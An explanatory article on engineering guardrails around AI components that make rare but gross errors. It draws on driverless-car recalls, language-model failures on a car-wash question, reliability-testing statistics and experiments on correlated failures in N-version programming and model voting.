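# Guardrails for AI components that make occasional gross errors

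## What makes a component that is rarely but absurdly wrong hard to engineer around?

A learned component, such as an image recogniser or a language model, is a part of a system that gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from written rules. Good ones are right nearly all the time but occasionally make a gross error, an output so wrong that a competent person would reject it at once, such as reading a truck as open sky. Nobody knows how to train these errors away entirely, so engineers who put learned components into cars, hospitals or schools surround them with guardrails. A guardrail is any part of the system, outside the learned component, that prevents, detects or limits the harm from its errors. It can be a second sensor, a speed limit in ordinary code or a person with a stop button. The practice borrows from safety engineering, which developed around aircraft, railways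 and chemical plants. Much of the difficulty is that safety engineering was designed for parts that fail in a different way.

Driverless cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, made clear errors of this kind in the spring of 2026. In Phoenix, Arizona, they failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into freeway construction zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered lanes with active roadworks by driving between the cones that closed them off, though even a learner on a first lesson knows what a row of cones means. Waymo reported these incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a defect notice filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator. The notice attributes the May incidents to software that put too much weight on avoiding other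 hazards, or failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

The year's best-known example from language models is harmless, which makes it easy to study. Someone who needs their car cleaned asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. They need to drive because the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) tested seven language models on six wordings of this question and on two similar errands (filling the tank and replacing a flat tyre). Six of the models gave "walk" a higher probability than "drive" in every wording of the car-wash question, with average odds ranging from about 9 to 1 to about a million to 1, and larger models were not consistently better. Across all three errands, those six models got 9 of 108 prompts right, while the seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, got 16 of 18. In a separate set of trials, *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026),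 roughly a tenth of the wrong answers acknowledged that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking, including one that said the user could drive the car through the wash bay on arrival.

### Why the average looks fine

TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of roughly 50 million driverless miles, in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. This good safety record is consistent with the cars driving through cones, because a car that drives through a closed lane and hits nobody doesn't add to the crash count, even if it alarms the road crew.

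Even a measure that counted such errors could hide them. Suppose one image in 10,000 shows a closed ramp, and an image recogniser misreads all of those images but no others. Its overall accuracy would be 99.99%, even though its accuracy on closed ramps would be zero.

Training pushes components towards this pattern. A learning algorithm normally minimises the average error over its training data, and as the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains, it tends to do so by trading worse performance on rare cases for better performance on common ones. The resulting average applies only to the mix of cases used to calculate it. The National Academies' example is a medical imaging system trained on a university hospital's patients and then used in a hospital that treats military veterans. In the ramp example, the same software would make ten times as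 many errors in a season with ten times as many roadworks.

The car-wash tests suggest how such a trade-off might work inside a language model. When the testers varied the distance, the models' preference for walking followed the same S-shaped curve as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking a short way is sensible. Hiding the distance moved every model towards "drive". Changing the stated goal, which determines the right answer, had smaller effects in no consistent direction. The rule "short trip, so walk" works for most errands, so it would score well on a test made up of ordinary errands.

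### Faults that copies share

Safety engineers distinguish two kinds of fault. Random hardware faults come from wear and chance, as when a relay sticks, a solder joint cracks, or a stray particle flips a bit in memory. They arise separately in each copy of a part, so engineers can measure their rate by running many copies and guard against them with redundancy, meaning spare copies. If one computer fails on 1 trip in 10,000 and a second fails independently at the same rate, both fail on 1 trip in 100 million. Three computers that take a majority vote go wrong only when at least two fail, which happens on about 3 trips in 100 million.

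Systematic faults are mistakes in the design, such as a wrong formula or a case that the programmer forgot. Every copy has the same mistake, and the same circumstances trigger it in all of them. Three computers running the same faulty program will all give the same wrong answer, so a majority vote among them leaves the failure rate at 1 in 10,000. This is called a common-cause failure, because one cause makes several supposedly separate safeguards fail together. Engineers traditionally guard against systematic faults beforehand by writing a specification, reviewing the design against it, testing each requirement and fixing the mistakes they find. Once someone corrects a mistake in ordinary code, it usually stays corrected.

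Gross errors are systematic faults, shared by every copy of a component. In its US recall report on the construction-zone defect, Waymo estimated that 100% of the 3,871 recalled vehicles had the defect. The seven cars that went between the cones on one day all showed the same fault.

The traditional defence works much less well, though, because a learned component has no full specification to review against. Its training data serves as its specification, which a National Academies study calls always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. An engineer cannot find the forgotten case by reading through the data. Many systems also work in what the same study calls an open world, where new kinds of object and event keep appearing even under the conditions the designers planned for.

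So developers tend to discover the triggers one at a time, after the errors have happened. On 20 June 2026 an empty robotaxi belonging to Zoox, another driverless-taxi company, drove into an active fire scene that was obscured by heavy smoke and not yet coned off. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox searched its records and found no other event of the kind, yet all 105 of its vehicles on public roads had the defect. In Utah, an AI program that drafts police reports wrote that an officer had turned into a frog. According to Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026), the officer's body camera had picked up the sound of a Disney film playing in the background, a trigger that developers would probably not have listed in advance.

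Language models are harder still to engineer around because text that seems unrelated to the question can trigger an error. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly in all 100 trials when the prompt imposed a fixed reasoning structure. When the same structure was placed inside two longer prompts of the kind companies use in products, the model was right in 0 of 20 trials with one and 6 of 20 with the other. A developer who tested only the short prompt would have had good reason to think the problem was solved.

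The rate of these errors depends largely on how often the component encounters a trigger, though a seemingly steady rate can make them look random from outside. Every copy that encounters the trigger is likely to fail. Chance also plays a part, because a language model picks its words partly at random, which is why the second product prompt gave some right answers and some wrong ones.

Repairs are uncertain for the same reason. Waymo updated its software in June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, all without collisions or injuries. California barred the cars from its freeways from 11 November, and Waymo recalled its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Something similar may be happening with school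 buses. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) notes that federal investigators are asking whether a software update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing stopped buses, because most of the violations came after the update. These repeat failures show that a completed fix guarantees little when nobody has the full list of triggers. They are not clean evidence about learned components alone, because driving software mixes learned parts with ordinary code and the filings do not separate the two.

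### Designing for failure anyway

When safety engineers cannot list every cause of failure, they can start from the hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a car at speed in a lane where people are working. Engineers identify the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, then choose measures against it and write them up as testable requirements. They can do much of this without knowing which arrangement of cones will cause the software to make a mistake. For example, it is sensible to require the car to slow down wherever a road crew might be, whatever the cause of the mistake.

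How a system should respond to a failure depends on whether stopping is safe. A fail-safe design enters a harmless state when a part fails. For example, a railway signal turns red, or a spring closes a gas valve. A fail-operational design has to keep working, perhaps at reduced performance, because it can't reach a harmless state immediately. The standard example is an airliner in flight. A car in the middle lane of a freeway is between the two, since it can stop, but stopping there may cause a crash.

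Either design needs some sign that a failure has happened. A dead sensor or a power cut is fairly easy to detect, but a gross error usually isn't, because the learned component keeps running and its wrong outputs have the same form as right ones. The system must also respond correctly to what it detects. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo's first remedy was to keep its cars away from places and weather with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads.

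Since any single safeguard can fail, engineers stack several, so that harm requires all of them to fail on the same occasion. They call this defence in depth. For a learned component, the layers come in a natural order, which a robotaxi approaching a closed ramp can illustrate:

1. An input check tests whether the component can handle this situation at all. The camera may be dirty, the image may be unlike anything in the training data (an out-of-distribution, or OOD, input), or the car may have left its operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions of weather, place and speed for which its makers designed it.
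2. The model, which is the learned component itself, produces its output: the ramp is open, drive on.
3. A confidence check compares the model's own estimate of its certainty with a threshold.
4. An output check tests the proposed action against fixed limits, for instance a map of planned closures.
5. A fallback is what the system does instead when one of the checks rejects the output. The car might slow down, take another route or pull over.
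6. A person, in the vehicle or at a remote desk, deals with whatever the fallback cannot resolve.

The input check and the confidence check are both monitors, components that estimate whether the learned component can be trusted on the current input. A checker, which is a simpler component than the model, performs the output check and can block or replace the model's output.

Waymo's June remedy had several of these layers. Besides improving recognition of construction zones, it made the cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one, improved the handling of planned closures, and gave remote staff more scope to help. Eleven incidents followed in the autumn. The number of incidents the layers prevented is not public, so it is unclear from this episode whether they were weak or merely imperfect.

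Layered safeguards can also fail when information doesn't pass between them. In October 2025, armed police handcuffed a student at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, after an AI security system flagged his empty crisp packet as a possible gun. Tsui and Sottile report in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* that school safety officials quickly determined that there was no weapon. But the principal did not know that they had cancelled the alert, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun*, and the police still came.

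### The arithmetic of a guardrail

How much does a guardrail help? A short formula covers most of what matters:

P(harmful output) = P(error) × P(guardrail misses it, given the error)

The first factor is how often the learned component is grossly wrong. The second is the share of those errors that the guardrail misses. The formula is cautious because it counts every missed error as harmful, though many do no damage in practice. It also assumes that the fallback is safe.

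Suppose the component is wrong once in 10,000 outputs and the guardrail misses 1% of errors. Then the chance of a harmful output is 1/10,000 × 1/100, or 1 in a million. A system that makes a million decisions a day produces, on average, 100 errors a day, one of which gets through.

A guardrail may miss only 1% of the errors its designers thought to test and still miss a whole class of the errors the component really makes, perhaps because both depend on the same camera. Suppose that class makes up a fifth of the real errors, and the guardrail misses 1% of the rest. Its true miss rate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.208. If the component makes an error in 1 of every 10,000 outputs, the chance of a harmful output is about 21 in a million, and 20 of those 21 come from the class the guardrail misses entirely.

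This changes which improvements are worth making. Making the guardrail ten times better at the errors it can already detect lowers the total from 20.8 to 20.1 in a million, while halving the blind spot lowers it to 10.9. Adding a second guardrail with the same blind spot lowers it only to 20.0, even if the two are otherwise independent. Multiplying the two 1% miss rates would give an estimate of 1 in 100 million, which is too low by a factor of about 2,000. The car-wash results suggest that real models share blind spots, since any of the six failing models would probably have approved the others' advice to walk.

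The formula leaves out false alarms, the correct outputs that a guardrail rejects, so a guardrail that blocks everything would score best. With a million decisions a day, a guardrail that rejects 1% of correct outputs would interrupt the system about 10,000 times a day to catch at most 100 errors, and few operators would leave it on for long.

Reducing the first factor, the component's error rate, has no such drawback, and it also reduces the errors in the guardrail's blind spot. If the component erred one tenth as often, with the same mix of errors, the 21 in a million would fall to about 2 without any change to the guardrail.

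## Why not test the model until gross errors are rare enough?

Training and testing a component until its gross errors are rare enough to accept works for modest targets, but a short calculation shows that the testing would take far too long for the error rates that aircraft or driverless cars need.

### The rule of three

Suppose a component fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance that it gets through N trials without failing is (1 − p)^N. A tester who has seen N clean trials can ask how large p could be before such a clean run becomes implausible, say only 5% likely:

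(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/N

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after N failure-free trials is about 3/N, so showing that the rate is below p takes about 3/p clean trials. The 3 becomes 4.6 at 99% confidence, or 4.7 at 95% confidence if the component fails once during the test. The 95% means that a component with a failure rate above the bound would pass a test this long at most 5% of the time, not that a component that passes has a 95% chance of being below the bound.

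To show that an image recogniser's gross error rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers therefore need to run it on 30,000 images without a gross error, which is easy once people have labelled the images. Showing that the rate is below 1 in a million takes 3 million images, which is expensive but possible.

Civil aviation usually aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets the target takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

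### Attempts to shorten the test

NASA engineers Butler and Finelli examined ways to shorten reliability testing in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies side by side would cut the wait to 114 years, but fault-tolerant flight systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

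Another shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended this trend and found that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew nearly 12-fold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing finds the frequent faults first and leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also make the program worse, so each one needs its own long run without failures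 before anyone can trust it.

Faster testing helps only if the component makes few decisions in service. A flight-control program handles ten or more inputs a second and already uses most of its computer's capacity. By Butler and Finelli's figures, a program that took one input a day could complete the necessary tests in 1.3 years at ten tests a second, but someone would still have to check more than 400 million answers.

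Testing several versions separately and multiplying their failure rates is also unreliable, because the versions may not fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, two will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But if they really fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably show no joint failure, and the engineers would wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

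According to Littlewood and Strigini, the avionics software standard of the time set no numerical limit on software errors because no available method could confirm with enough confidence that software met one. It gave guidance on good engineering practice instead.

### How many miles?

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, applied the same statistics to driverless cars. The US traffic death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. The table shows how many miles of driving each of three kinds of claim needs, and how long 100 cars would take to cover them, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph.

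| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Rate is no worse than the human rate, after a test with no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 1.6 million miles (1 month) |
| Rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 51 million miles (2.3 years) |
| Rate is 20% better than the human rate (with an 80% chance that the test detects this) | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 65 million miles (3 years) |

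The right-hand column has held up well. Waymo's roughly 50 million driverless miles were enough to show a large difference in crashes, but provide far less evidence about deaths. Even if nobody had died in those miles, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the death rate at 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate.

### What prior belief can buy

These calculations don't use anything the engineers knew before the test. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor uses that knowledge to state how probable each possible failure rate seems, then updates those probabilities with the test results. But hardly anyone can justify a full curve of probabilities for rates near 1 in 100 million, and when a test produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on that curve.

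Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In the version by Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the assessor supplies a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal ε, and a floor below which no real vehicle could go. Infinitely many curves fit those statements. The method finds the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion. If the aim is to show that the rate is below p, and N miles have passed without a failure, the assessor can then claim a confidence of

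θ(1 − ε)^N / [θ(1 − ε)^N + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^N]

In odds, a prior confidence of 90% is 9 to 1 and the 95% that the assessor wants is 19 to 1, so the test has to improve the odds by a factor of only 2.1. That takes about 0.75/p clean miles instead of 3/p. If p is the human death rate, that is 69 million miles, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence needs to improve the odds by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles.

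The drawback is that the assessor in this example must be 90% confident, before the car drives on public roads, that it is 100 times safer than a human driver. Even then, no number of miles without a death can justify a claim that the car is safer than that. The method also requires much more driving once deaths have occurred. With 43 deaths, it requires 79 billion miles to support a claim for which the classical calculation requires 5 billion.

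Littlewood and Strigini had already noticed how heavily conclusions from testing depend on the prior. If a system needs a median time to failure of a million hours and its makers will test it for only a thousand, they must essentially believe that it meets the target before they start testing.

### Why learned components make it harder

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, that they match the conditions of real use, and that the component does not change. All three assumptions are doubtful for a learned component.

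Successive camera frames show almost the same scene, so a million frames from 100 drives may provide little more evidence than 100 independent trials. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) calculated how much confidence a failure-free record justifies when an assessor doubts that outcomes are independent. As the record grew, this confidence first rose and then fell towards zero, because a very long run without failures can also mean that conditions happened to suit a poor component. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) had reported a similar result.

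Mismatched test data can do more damage. Suppose the recogniser from the earlier example, which misreads every closed ramp, is tested on images of which only one in a million shows a closed ramp. It has a 74% chance of passing 300,000 test images without an error, and that result would seem to show a failure rate below 1 in 100,000. In a city where one image in 10,000 shows a closed ramp, its failure rate would be ten times that bound. Collecting more images from the same source would tighten the bound but leave closed ramps just as underrepresented.

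Operating conditions and the component itself also change over time. The National Academies argue that developers must continually retrain systems that work in an open world. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that testing supports a reliability claim only if the testers used the version of the software that the claim covers. On that view, testing must start again after every retraining.

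Conservative Bayesian inference can preserve some of the old evidence, though often less than one might hope. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million clean miles and then gets a new software version. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, all the miles carry over. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, the new version needs another 19 million miles. At 80%, it needs 170 million, more than the old version originally needed. This happens because the assessor started with a strong belief that the old version met the engineering goal, but has only the weaker belief that the new one is no worse than its predecessor.

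Even a change of season can greatly reduce the value of earlier tests. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) considered a car that kept the same software and stayed in the same city. They assumed 90% confidence that spring and summer were no more dangerous than autumn and winter. In their example, 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the colder months could replace only about 120 from the warmer ones.

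### Simulators, searches and large fleets

Developers can reasonably reply that they no longer have to wait for rare events on real roads. A simulator can produce dangerous situations more often than they really occur and then correct for the difference. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with importance sampling. Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens once in 100,000 miles of real traffic and once in 100 miles in the simulator. Each resulting crash in the simulator then counts as a thousandth of a crash. The estimate is unbiased and needs far fewer simulated miles.

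But this method is only as good as its traffic model. Liu and colleagues calibrate theirs against recorded driving and crash statistics, and describe traffic with variables such as the vehicles' positions, speeds and headings. Their simulator creates danger by making another vehicle behave more aggressively. If the simulator never produces a row of cones that the recogniser misreads, reweighting the results can't show how often that happens.

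The results so far are also for a fairly easy case. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports a test of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. The system crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate, and the testers discovered several dangerous situations previously unknown to them. These findings are useful, but a few thousand miles of ordinary test-driving would have exposed a crash rate that high. No one has yet demonstrated that the method can show that a car is safer than a human driver.

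A targeted search for failures gives developers faults to fix, but if it finds none, they can't infer a failure rate unless they know how well the search covered real conditions. Liu and colleagues also tested 14 driving skills, of which Autoware.Universe had 6. To certify a skill from a limited number of cases, they assume that a car that passes one case will probably pass similar ones. Littlewood and Strigini warned against this kind of assumption in 1993, because a small change in a program's input can completely change its output.

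Large fleets shorten testing the most. At Kalra and Paddock's assumed pace, Waymo's 4,488 cars would drive 275 million miles in under four months and 11 billion in about 11 years. They would still need 76 years to reach the aviation target of 3 billion hours.

But passengers and other road users bear the risk while developers gather the evidence. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) calls this a cyclic dependency, because developers ought to resolve the uncertainty before they deploy, but only deployment at scale can resolve it. Driving conditions also change as a service expands. Waymo was operating in 10 US cities by early 2026, and miles driven in Phoenix are only partial evidence of how its cars will perform in Miami. The system being tested changes too when developers update the software, as Waymo did in June.

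### Moving the burden of proof

Littlewood and Strigini advised designing systems so that they don't need such extreme reliability from complex software. They cited guidelines for the UK nuclear industry, under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed more safety had to get it from separate safety mechanisms.

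Guardrails apply the same idea to learned components. In the earlier arithmetic, a model that errs once in 10,000 outputs and a guardrail that misses 1% of those errors together let through one harmful output in a million. Showing that rate for a model alone would take 3 million error-free trials. With the guardrail, the model needs only 30,000 error-free trials, and showing that the guardrail misses no more than 1% of errors takes another 300 trials, each containing an error that it must catch.

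Each of those 300 trials needs a real error, and a model that makes one error in 10,000 outputs has to produce about 3 million outputs to supply them. Testing the guardrail on the model's natural errors therefore takes as long as testing the whole system, so the apparent saving of almost 99% disappears.

A guardrail reduces the road testing needed only if engineers can establish its reliability in some other way, which is much easier when the guardrail is simple. For example, a rule in ordinary code might cap the car's speed near roadworks. As long as the car has the correct location of the roadworks, the rule works the same way whatever led the model to propose 50 mph, so engineers can test it with dangerous proposals of their own without waiting for the model to make a mistake. They can also check the code against a written specification, which they cannot do for the model. Zhao and colleagues'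 figure of 69 million miles depends on evidence of this kind. Their example of what could justify 90% confidence before road testing is a learned driving system backed up by simpler safety channels that contain no machine learning.

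## Does adding a second model or taking a vote help?

To catch a component's occasional gross errors, engineers can run two components and compare their outputs, or run three and take a vote. In triple redundancy, the standard arrangement, a voter passes on any output that at least two of the three components give. The components have to differ, because copies of one model share its gross errors. Researchers have measured how much such differences help since the 1980s, first with ordinary programs and recently with language models. Voting usually produces fewer errors than the average component does, but the improvement is far smaller than multiplying the error rates would suggest.

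### Several teams, one specification

Chen and Avizienis proposed N-version programming in 1978. Several teams each write a program from the same specification without talking to each other, and the system runs every version on each input and acts on the majority's answer. The hope is that the teams will make different mistakes, so that two versions rarely fail on the same input.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program takes simulated radar readings, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions (for example, whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius) and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students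 could not discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted 28th program.

Individually, the programs were good. Six never failed, and the average program failed on 702 of the million inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on only about 127 inputs, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog The Shape of Code.

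The shared mistakes were ordinary. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the wrong answer in close cases because of rounding. The common faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all appeared in programs from both universities, and the student with the most experience of real-time programming made several of the same mistakes.

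Voting still helped. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that an average group of three programs, deciding by majority, would fail on about 37 inputs in a million. That failure rate is 19 times lower than a single program's, but about 25 times higher than it would be if the programs failed independently.

### Why independent teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how teams that never communicate can produce programs that fail together. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on input x. If two teams work separately, the chance that both of their programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that the system will meet gives

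P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the value we would get if failures were independent. The second measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. It is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

In the 1986 experiment, the mean failure rate was 702 in a million. If the programs had failed independently, two of them would have failed together at about the square of that rate, or 0.5 in a million. The average pair actually failed together on 13 inputs in a million, so the variance term accounts for about 12.5 of the 13.

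In the worst case, every team's image recogniser misreads every closed ramp and nothing else. The probability of failure, θ, is then 1 for closed ramps and 0 for all other images, so two recognisers fail together exactly as often as one does alone.

According to the formula, adding voters helps only on inputs that fewer than half of the possible programs get wrong. When more than half get an input wrong, adding voters makes the system more likely to fail, however many are added. If θ is 0.6, for instance, a single program fails 60% of the time and a vote of three fails 65% of the time.

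Even when every input causes only a small share of programs to fail, a vote can require many versions. Eckhardt and Lee worked through an example in which the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000 and no input causes more than a tenth of programs to fail. Reaching a failure rate of 1 in a billion would take 17 versions, compared with five if failures were independent.

### The beta-factor

Engineers rarely know how difficult each input is, so in practice they often summarise shared failures with a single number. The beta-factor, β, is the fraction of a component's failures whose cause also makes its partner fail. If each component fails with probability p, then

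P(both fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

Suppose p is 1 in 10,000 and β is 5%. The first term is then 5 in a million, and the second is less than a hundredth of that. Adding the second component makes the system about 20 times safer. If the two components failed independently, it would be 10,000 times safer. The improvement cannot exceed 1/β, however reliable the components are.

Engineers commonly assume a β of 1% to 10% for duplicated hardware, depending on how well they have separated the two units. β is essentially 100% for a design fault in two copies of the same software. The average pair of student programs shared 13 of each program's 702 failures, which gives a β of about 2%.

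The beta-factor's weakness is that it depends on the inputs. If two recognisers both tend to miss closed ramps but otherwise make different mistakes, their β will be higher in a city with more roadworks. For this reason, Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation figure could describe how programs fail together.

### The same experiment with coding agents

N-version programming never became common, partly because three versions of a program cost roughly three times as much as one. Coding agents, which are language models that can write and run software, have made extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to five agent systems running 23 models between them, and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed an acceptance test of 200 cases and went on to the million-input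 test.

These 48 programs averaged 387 failures each, though 27 never failed. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three. With majority voting, the groups averaged 131 failures, and 11,844 of them had none.

If the programs had failed independently at the average rate, a group of three would have failed on 3 × (387/1,000,000)² of inputs, or about 0.45 in a million. The real groups failed about 290 times as often. The table compares the two experiments. Its figures for student groups and for pairs are calculated from the published counts.

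| Failures per million inputs | 27 student programs (1986) | 48 coding-agent programs (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| One program, on average | 702 | 387 |
| Vote of three, if failures were independent | 1.5 | 0.45 |
| Vote of three, actual | 37 | 131 |
| Both programs in a pair wrong | 13 | 57 |

The coding agents wrote better programs than the students but gained much less from voting, a factor of 3 compared with 19. This is probably because many of the agents' programs fail on the same inputs. The published totals match a pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs, and two others share another ten failures. In that pattern, about 31% of groups include at least two of the 18 and so fail on all 419 inputs, just as one of the 18 would alone. All but 46 of the remaining groups never fail.

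Even the factor of 3 overstates the benefit of voting, because one very bad program failed on 10,469 inputs and accounts for more than half of the average of 387. Without it, the average program would fail on 173 inputs, and voting would reduce this only to about 123. In this experiment, voting mainly protected against picking a very bad program.

The 18 programs share a mistake in geometry. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, but the programs calculate the circle that passes through all three points. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that contains the points. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in the work of several agents. By contrast, *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) reports that no single fault in the 1986 experiment appeared in more than four of the 27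 student programs. Using different models and languages did not guarantee different mistakes, but both experiments use the same small task, which is too little evidence to conclude that language models in general are less varied than students.

A larger vote would have helped here, because the 18 programs are a minority of the 48. All 48 voting together would have got every input right. But a group of five chosen at random would have had about a 27% chance of including at least three of the 18, which is a majority.

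### When the specification is at fault

A shared specification can also cause shared failures, and it was their main cause in most of the early experiments that Bishop reviewed. In one study of reactor protection software, only 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification, but they included 10 of the 18 left after acceptance testing. When the specification was incomplete or ambiguous, programmers had to guess what was intended, and they sometimes made the same guess.

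Knight and Leveson used a specification that an earlier experiment had already helped to correct, and they believed that none of the common faults came from it. The 2026 repeat did find an ambiguity in the specification, which allows two ways of comparing an angle with a limit that are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different answers after rounding. This ambiguity probably explains only the ten inputs that two programs shared. The other 419 come from the mistake about circles, which is an error in the programs. The fault analysis by Ron and colleagues therefore doesn't really support their claim that most of the errors can be traced to weaknesses in the specification.

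Better specifications help. Later experiments had a formal procedure for sending corrections to every team, and the last one that Bishop describes had no specification faults left after acceptance testing. Its average group of three programs was about 13 times more reliable than a single program, compared with 4 times in an earlier NASA study. But if the specification is wrong, every version that follows it will make the same error, and the vote won't catch it.

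The problem is harder to fix for learned components because their training data is their specification, and language models from different companies learn from much of the same text.

### Different language models, same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models make the same mistake. On one public leaderboard, 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

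Some of this agreement is unsurprising because some wrong options are more tempting than others, but the reason models agree makes no difference to a vote. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Replacing the models in a vote with more accurate ones may therefore reduce the number of errors but make the remaining errors more likely to coincide.

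When models make the same mistakes, a vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5% of the time. On the questions that models got wrong, an average of 87% of the failing models chose the same wrong option. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote could not identify which one.

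Majority voting beat 11 of the 15 models, so Manrique and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that it does not help. The average model scored about 75%, however, and a vote of 15 such models with independent errors would have been right about 98% of the time. Voting is reasonable for someone who doesn't know which model is best, but someone who has tested the models on a few hundred relevant questions would do better to use the winner.

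Another option is to pick models that fail differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to identify such models without testing them on the task itself. They collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much smaller two models' answers became when compressed together instead of separately. Answers with a similar structure compress well together. After correcting for length and character frequency, Tieman and Markou used the result to measure how differently two models write.

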